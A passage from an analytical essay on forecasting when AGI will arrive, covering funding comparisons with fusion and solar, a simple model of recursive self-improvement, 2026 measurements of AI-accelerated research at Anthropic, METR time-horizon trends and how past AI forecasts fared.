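But we can't conclude that the money would have worked. The planners wrote that the dates depended on results in physics and engineering as well as on budgets. The government built only one of the plan's large machines, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. Its most important experiments were repeatedly postponed, and it never reached breakeven. By 2000 the Japanese and European programmes were both considerably larger than the American one, according to Rowberg, but neither has produced a demonstration reactor. More money would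 probably have brought fusion closer, but nobody knows by how many years.

### Who spends how much

There is no common measure of spending on fusion, quantum computing, self-driving cars, solar power and AI. The Fusion Industry Association and McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2025) count money private companies raised. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) counts corporate investment, including takeovers, and the IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2024) mostly counts the cost of building solar plants. Companies rarely publish what they spend on self-driving cars, so the table uses the funding round Waymo announced in 2024.

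| Technology | Approximate amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | $2.6 billion | Year to July 2025 | Private funding |
| Quantum computing | $2 billion | 2024 | Start-up funding |
| Self-driving cars | $5.6 billion | 2024 | One round, by Waymo |
| Solar power | $500 billion | 2024 | Mostly new solar plants |
| AI | $252 billion | 2024 | Corporate investment |

Government spending adds to the fusion figure. Manheimer puts the US budget for civilian magnetic fusion at about $740 million a year. The US government also pays private fusion companies when they reach agreed technical goals, but Congress gave that program only $200 million over five years, according to *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026).

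In the table, AI appears close to solar power and far from fusion. However, people spend $500 billion a year on solar power because it is already cheap, so the spending is largely a result of solar's success and can't explain it. Some AI spending also results from success, since companies build data centres partly to serve existing customers.

AI's budget has grown since 2021. In Zoellner's comparison of AGI with fusion, the largest AI projects cost tens of millions of dollars and people often called them too expensive, while fusion had tens of billions. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 30 times what the United States spent on magnetic fusion in the twentieth century, adjusted for inflation.

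These figures aren't strictly comparable. Zoellner was describing the cost of single projects, while Anthropic's commitments cover many years and include the computers used to serve customers. The company may also be unable to meet those commitments. Even so, fusion has clearly lost its lead in funding.

### Money did not buy driverless cars on time

Self-driving cars are the best test of whether money is enough to make a technology arrive quickly, because their developers had plenty of it. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that the industry had spent about $100 billion. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before closing it. The Human Genome Project, by comparison, finished early on $2.7 billion. The amount spent doesn't separate the early technologies from the late ones among those cited in this debate.

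Whether there is something useful to buy seems to matter more. Public money sped up the Covid-19 vaccines because the companies already had a design to test. In 2017, a carmaker could not have bought software for handling rare situations at any price, because nobody had written it. Money paid for more attempts and kept Waymo going for the fifteen years they took.

AI companies can buy chips, electricity and experiments, and so far, buying more of these has reliably produced better models. If AGI needs only more of the same, their money should make it arrive much sooner. If it needs a new idea, money still helps because companies can hire more researchers to look for one, but the effect on the date is much less predictable.

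### Sales that pay for the next version

A feedback loop exists when progress makes further progress easier. In the simplest kind, a company sells an early version of a product, spends the income on a better one, and sells that to more people.

Solar power had this loop from the beginning. In 1958 solar cells were far too expensive for ordinary electricity, but satellite builders bought them because they had few alternatives. Later buyers put panels on offshore platforms, remote telephone relays and houses far from the grid, where solar competed with diesel generators or batteries that needed replacing. Each market was bigger than the last and needed a lower price.

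Fusion developers have had almost nothing to sell, because a plant that produces less electricity than it consumes is useless to a power company. Fusion research therefore depended on politicians for funding, and its budget fell when they stopped worrying about oil. Quantum computing is in a similar position, though companies do sell researchers access to their machines.

AI is much more like solar power than fusion in this respect. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune. But the company still made an operating loss in that quarter because sales don't yet cover the cost of growth. Its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, so it needs either much higher sales or patient investors.

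The loop is also little help in predicting when a particular ability will arrive. Tesla funded its work on self-driving by selling millions of cars with driver assistance, and still missed Musk's target dates by years. Customers pay for what is useful to them, which may not be what AGI requires.

### Practice that teaches the producers

In the second feedback loop, manufacturers learn by making things, which is the usual explanation for Wright's law. Fusion companies can't learn this way yet.

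AI companies appear to learn quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Using a model can also improve its successor. If a model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, developers can check the answers automatically, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. The next model solves harder problems, and those solutions make better training data.

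This feedback loop works best where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to collect examples of good business strategy, or of research projects that were worth three years' work. Production may therefore make AI very cheap and very good at checkable tasks without enabling it to do everything else.

### AI that does AI research

The third loop could make AI different from every technology on either list, because AI can write the code for its own successors and test ideas for improving them. Solar panels and vaccines can't do this kind of work. In the extreme version, called recursive self-improvement, AI develops the next AI without human help, and neither list provides a base rate for that.

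A simple model shows when this loop would speed things up. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given set of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Suppose that

growth rate of A = c × L ÷ A^β,

where c is a constant. More labour means faster growth. Dividing by A^β slows growth as the software improves, because researchers find the easy ideas first. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If people do all the research, each doubling of A requires 2^β times as many researchers just to keep the growth rate where it was.

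Now suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on them, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − β).

Growth accelerates if β is less than 1, because each improvement adds enough research labour to more than make up for new ideas being harder to find, and slows down if β is greater than 1. Economists often write r = 1/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Growth therefore accelerates when r > 1.

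A small difference in r matters a lot. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about four months. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and the tenth takes almost five years.

The estimates fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, estimated r from the history of several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), chose 1.2 as their best guess for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These estimates are rough because nobody has good records of how much effort went into each improvement. Eventually, r should fall as software approaches whatever limits exist.

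### Can research speed up without more chips?

The model leaves out experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and this takes chips as well as labour. Suppose that research effort depends on both, with a share a coming from labour and the rest from a fixed stock of chips:

effort = L^a × (chips)^(1 − a).

The condition for acceleration becomes a × r > 1. If labour and chips matter equally, a is 0.5, so r has to be greater than 2. Davidson and Houlden's best guess for r is 1.2, which would make a × r equal to 0.6, and progress would slow down even with unlimited AI researchers.

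The problem is worse if labour and computing power are poor substitutes, because researchers with no chips can't test anything. If they are good substitutes, clever researchers can get more out of each experiment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle which is true using data from four AI companies, but the two reasonable models they fitted gave opposite answers.

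The history of computer chips is another reason for caution. Engineers have used computers to design better ones for decades, so chips already had a weak version of this loop. Yet Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Design software helped engineers maintain the pace, but the pace didn't accelerate. But people still did much of the work, so we can't infer from this case what would happen if computers did all of it.

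### What happened in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of the company's research AI was doing. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, meaning that it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then analyzed how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90%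 of it.

We can't infer a speed-up from this figure. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be lower, because supervised work still takes time, or higher, because AI also saves time on tasks that people lead. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, and nobody has shown how well they match human judgement.

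METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured speed more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

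The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9 from the main calculation, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what its staff had found most informative.

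Anthropic's own estimate was similar to its evaluator's, though both used much of the same data. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low.

By contrast, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

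In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International, which reported the remark, used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors. That claim is much weaker than the usual one and is compatible with the October report, since AI could contribute a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements rather than an impression.

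In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI can do a whole research project. They gave AI agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved by inventing a new training technique, which the agents had never seen. The agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. This was a single hard problem, chosen because people had solved it, but the result still suggests that AI speeds up research mainly by doing the tasks that researchers give it.

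AI is also getting better at choosing those tasks. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away, and stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck. That timeline is possible, but METR's result doesn't show that r is greater than 1, because Anthropic was adding chips throughout and the model's condition is about what would happen without them. A one-time doubling of the pace could also come from AI taking over the easiest half of the work, after which the remaining half would limit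 the pace.

### Todd and Erdil on the end of fast growth

In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made one of the best-known cases for AGI by 2030. He mostly uses "AGI" to mean AI that matches people at the majority of knowledge work, though he cares more about when AI can meaningfully contribute to AI research.

Todd's argument starts from inputs. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and better methods made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Multiplying the two gives twelvefold growth a year in "effective" computing power. This grew about 300,000-fold between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Todd expected another increase of that size by around 2028. Developers had also found new ways to use computing power, such as training models to reason,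 letting them think for longer, and giving them tools for long tasks.

Todd then argues that this growth can't last. He expected the largest training runs to cost about $10 billion by 2028. A tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, and another tenfold increase would cost trillions. At the rate companies were buying AI chips, the chips would use over 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use over 40%. TSMC, the leading chipmaker, could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. Talented researchers would also run short.

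Todd therefore expects growth to slow between about 2028 and 2032 unless AI has become good enough to pay for its own expansion or do its own research. If computing power and efficiency each grew by only 50% a year, an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. He gave the fast and slow outcomes roughly even odds, though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. Because of the expected slowdown, the yearly chance of AGI should peak around the end of the decade and then fall. The yearly chance follows the same pattern in Davidson's model when each trial is a 1% increase in computing power.

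Erdil accepts much of this but expects a longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put the full automation of remote work around 2045. He doubts that AI researchers could cause an explosion in software progress without more computing power. Researchers and computing power have grown together, so the record doesn't show that extra researchers would achieve much without extra chips. He also thinks people underestimate the abilities AI still lacks, such as pursuing a goal coherently for months. Tasks that seem easy to us, like seeing and moving, have often been the hardest to automate.

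In a related argument that year, he and Besiroglu told Patel that each major new ability, such as playing games or using language, had come with an enormous increase in computing power. If AGI requires many more such abilities and spending can grow tenfold only a few more times, they argued, that growth will end before AI has gained them all.

Todd and Erdil use the same limit on inputs to support opposite conclusions. They disagree about how many abilities AI still lacks and whether it can do research without a matching increase in chips. On money, events since then have supported Todd more, since Anthropic's commitments alone are in the range he thought would be hard to reach. METR's assessment also supports him, while Owen and Bye's experiment supports Erdil. It would be a better test if a company's chip supply grew slowly for a year while its AI researchers kept improving. Todd's fast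 outcome requires progress to continue under those conditions, while Erdil's argument implies that it would slow down.

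## Can the trend in AI capability be extrapolated?

Todd and Erdil disagree about what drives AI progress. Other forecasters skip that question, plot AI capability by year and extend the line. Solar power and fusion both had steady trends, but fusion still hasn't supplied power to anyone. People who expect AGI soon often treat a steady trend as a sign that a technology will arrive early, because forecasts that ignored solar's trend did badly.

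### Fusion's trend

Fusion fuel can keep itself hot only if it gains heat at least as fast as it loses heat. When deuterium and tritium fuse, they produce a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which can stay and warm the rest of the fuel. In 1955 the physicist John Lawson worked out the conditions for a useful reactor.

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through the derivation. Hot fuel loses energy as radiation even if nothing else cools it. Below about 50 million degrees, it radiates more than the helium can replace, however dense it is. Above that temperature, the fuel also has to hold its heat for long enough. Let n be its density, T its temperature and τ its confinement time, which is roughly how long the heat takes to leak out. At the temperatures a reactor would use, approximately,

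heating from fusion ∝ (n × T)²

heat leaking out ∝ n × T ÷ τ

heating ÷ leakage ∝ n × T × τ.

The last quantity is the triple product. The Lawson criterion is the combination of temperature and n × τ at which fusion heating exceeds all the losses, so the fuel needs no outside heat. A power plant doesn't quite have to reach that point, but Wurzel and Hsu think a magnetic reactor probably needs a gain of at least 20.

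They also plot the record triple product for each kind of experiment by year. From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, the tokamak record doubled about every two years, similar to Moore's law, and rose roughly ten-thousandfold. The growth stopped after the Japanese tokamak JT-60U set a record in 1996 that no tokamak has clearly beaten since.

JT-60U's triple product was within a factor of ten of what a power plant needed, so a little over three more doublings would have been enough. Someone extending the trend in 1996 would have expected a plasma that good by about 2003.

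Tokamaks hadn't reached a physical limit. Their records had come largely from bigger machines, and the next big one, ITER, won't start before 2034. A forecaster in 1996 should therefore have asked who would pay for the next machine and when it would be ready, much as Todd asks where AI companies will get their chips after 2028.

The triple product also covers only part of the goal. Wurzel and Hsu count economics and social acceptance as equally important, and most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products because they expect those designs to do better on those counts. The triple product is also an imperfect measure of energy gain. In August 2021, NIF set a gain record for laser fusion without setting a triple-product record.

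Fusion research was progressing quickly toward a target that physicists could calculate, and was already close to it, but extrapolation still gave the wrong date. AI is also progressing quickly, but forecasters don't agree on what the target is.

### What a time horizon is

AI's closest equivalent to the triple product is METR's time horizon. It measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

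1. Collect over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt them, and average the times of those who succeed. (METR estimates the times for some tasks, including many of the longest.)
3. Let the model attempt each task six times.
4. Fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer.

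The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With a made-up β of 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of less than two hours and a 99% horizon of about two minutes. The horizon is therefore much shorter for anyone who wants several of Karpathy's nines. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

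The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project.

A model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

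### How fast it has grown

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) reported faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days on its original tasks and 89 days on an expanded set.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 7 months | 3 times |
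| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, expanded tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

The difference between the last two rows comes only from the choice of tasks.

The horizon reached about 5 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, had raised that forecast to more than 100 hours.

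These newer numbers are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is this wide because METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that too few of its tasks are difficult for the best models. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

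METR then built longer and more open-ended tasks and published the results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

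The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest.

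But equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look too fast while models were in this easier range, but they had mostly passed it by the end of 2024, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

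### The sigmoid fit

The flattening curve that Alexander ranked first among mistaken plateaus comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper.

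A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours in December, but Opus 4.5 wasn't among the 15 models. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours.

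Ge and colleagues made more modest claims than Alexander's ranking suggests. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that data alone couldn't rule out either view. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. But their abstract makes the much stronger claim that the data "does not support exponential growth".

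Their sigmoid had a far smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because they had fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms. When errors are in minutes, missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% counts 900 times as much as missing a 5-minute horizon by 10%. The sigmoid could therefore get a low error by matching only the few newest models well.

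They also proposed a second model, which is more interesting because it gives a reason for a slowdown. It treats an AI's ability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows a separate sigmoid. The language model's curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, just as reasoning models arrived and kept growth going, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its inflection point in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

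METR's November results don't show that plateau, at least on tasks a computer can grade. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several such sigmoids, spaced out in time, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. Their plateau forecast therefore assumes there will be no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to others.

METR doesn't fit sigmoids to its data, because tiny differences in the early part of the curve can change the predicted ceiling enormously. The algebra shows why. A sigmoid with ceiling C is

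h = C × eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ),

where x rises steadily with time. Early on, eˣ is tiny, so h is almost exactly C × eˣ, which is an exponential. Doubling C and starting x slightly lower gives nearly the same early curve, so the data can't distinguish a ceiling of ten hours from one of ten thousand.

The same algebra limits what the exponential's supporters can claim. At its inflection point, a sigmoid is still at half the value of the exponential it first resembled. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the bottom, so one such measurement can't show whether growth has begun to slow. For the newest models, METR's remark that it has seen no sign of a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

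A sceptic can make a better case by identifying a specific input that can't keep growing as fast. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* accepts that horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, but expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once this training takes up a sizable share of all computing, it can't keep growing faster than the total budget. Despite predicting this slowdown, the post gives a median of three years to AGI.

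### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that if nobody understands what drives a trend, we should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has, a rule he calls Lindy's law. His example is a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, another within the hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

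The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years, then

chance it ends within t more years = 1 − T ÷ (T + t).

Alexander starts the current era of AI in 2019, so by 2026 it had lasted seven years. The chance of it ending within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and within seven more, 50%.

The answer depends on when the trend began. Counting from 2017, which Alexander gives as the date of OpenAI's first GPT model, lowers the chance of the trend ending within two years to 18%. The faster growth began only around the start of 2024, almost three years ago, so the chance of that pace ending within two years is about 40%. Expecting seven more years of growth therefore doesn't justify assuming seven more years at the current speed.

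The choice of trend matters even more. "No AGI" is also a pattern, and it has lasted since AI research began in 1956. After 70 years, the rule gives a median wait of 70 more, which means 2096, and a chance of 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%, that AGI arrives in the next ten years. (Davidson's formula gave 2.6% for the same period because it starts from the assumption that AGI is a hard problem. Alexander's rule, like Laplace's, contains no such assumption.)

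The two applications conflict if the time horizon measures progress towards AGI. Even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would double twelve times in the next seven years, from 12 hours to about 49,000, or 25 years of full-time work. It is hard to imagine an AI doing projects of that size in 2033 while AGI remains 63 years away.

So the rule doesn't avoid the reference class problem. A forecaster still has to decide whether to treat AI in 2026 as a seven-year-old trend that is still going or a seventy-year-old project that hasn't succeeded, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The first description uses more of the evidence because it includes what AI systems can now do. But a forecaster can't use it to predict AGI until someone connects the time horizon to AGI.

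### What the measure leaves out

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed that connection in 2025, soon after METR published its first chart. They argued that the time people need for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that a 50% success rate is a low standard.

METR replies to the second point that the trend in 80% horizons is very similar, though the horizons are shorter. It replies to the first that it has found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by factors of hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable tasks. METR therefore accepts much of the criticism. An AI with an 8-hour horizon can't do every 8-hour job, and METR doesn't claim that it can.

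The more serious objection is that METR's main tasks are much tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR itself found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fall substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automated scoring.

METR's November results include some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design a new test of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But models were improving at these tasks. Newsroom America reports that the best recent models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

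Other evidence from November supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by comparing an extrapolation of METR's horizons, based on Epoch AI's index, with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. For 1 September, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

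Part of this gap comes from comparing the best models anywhere with the ones each company was using. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees assign are impossible, even a perfect AI would never reach 80%. METR also didn't measure the 26.7 hours directly. But none of this seems likely to remove a gap of more than thirtyfold, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

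AI became more useful for real work as its time horizons on METR's tasks rose, but this improvement lagged behind the horizons. In trials with experienced open-source programmers, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down. Its later data suggest that newer models speed them up, probably by more than the raw figures show, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to make faster.

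### From a horizon to a date

Even with a perfect measure of AI capability, a forecaster would have to decide what level to set as the target. Cotra doubts the time horizon means much beyond a few weeks of work, because long projects can usually be divided into short ones. A person debugging a program for an hour can't easily share the job, but a team can split up a month of programming. Almost no single task takes a year, except perhaps a hard mathematical proof. In an extreme case, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could divide any project between them and finish it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

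Others might require a horizon of a working year or a whole career. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach each target at a constant pace. These dates only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours, or two working weeks | 2.7 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 2,000 hours, or a working year | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
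| 80,000 hours, or a career | 12.7 | 2030 | 2033 |

The largest target is a thousand times the smallest, but choosing it delays the predicted date by only three to six years because growth is exponential. So disagreement about the target doesn't matter much if the trend holds and measures the right thing. People who expect AGI soon could make this argument more often.

They can make a similar reply to Naam. A gap of 133 times is about seven doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every four months, they are only about two and a half years behind horizons on METR's tasks. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, METR's line can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given horizon on real work. But Naam's evidence that the gap is growing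 covers four months at one company, which is too little to establish a trend.

### Who has to make the case?

Alexander puts the burden of proof on the sceptics by asking anyone who predicts a plateau to explain it or accept his default. Naam puts it on the forecasters, who he thinks should give up their extrapolations now that they have data from real work.

Alexander is right to ask for a reason from people who predict that the trend will soon flatten. The single sigmoid of Ge and colleagues failed at once, as the IEA's solar projections did. Their two-part model comes closer because it includes a cause, but they don't explain why no new breakthrough should follow. The post about reinforcement learning does better because it gives a reason that anyone with access to the companies' budgets could check.

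But a sceptic could be right even if the trend continues. Horizons could keep doubling for years on tasks a computer can mark while AI still lacked something that AGI requires, such as the judgement to choose a good research project. The burden of proof here falls on those who extrapolate, because METR's trend is evidence only about the kinds of task it includes. They would need a long record of steady improvement on work that is hard to mark. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

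## How have forecasts about AI itself turned out?

People have been forecasting AI for almost seventy years, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed for AI to serve as its own reference class. Using this class avoids the question of whether AI is more like fusion or solar power, though someone still has to choose which forecasts to count.

The famous early forecasts about AI were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years late. The theorem prediction took until at least 1996 to come true, when a program settled an algebra problem from the 1930s, and arguably until 2026. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work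 a man can do within twenty years, which amounts to forecasting AGI by 1985.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found 95 such predictions among 257 published statements about AI from 1950 to 2012, and reduced each to a single year. More than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions looked similar whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or were still open.

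But their sample contains only people who chose to publish a date. Polls of researchers, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), were more cautious. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of those polled thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. In 2011, 35 people at another conference gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. Nobody can score these polls yet, but they don't fit the field's reputation for constant over-optimism.

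### The researcher surveys

The first large set of forecasts that we can score comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In 2016 they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The survey covered human-level AI and when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Grace repeated it in 2022 with the same questions. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), and the first five outcomes below are his.

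| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
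| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

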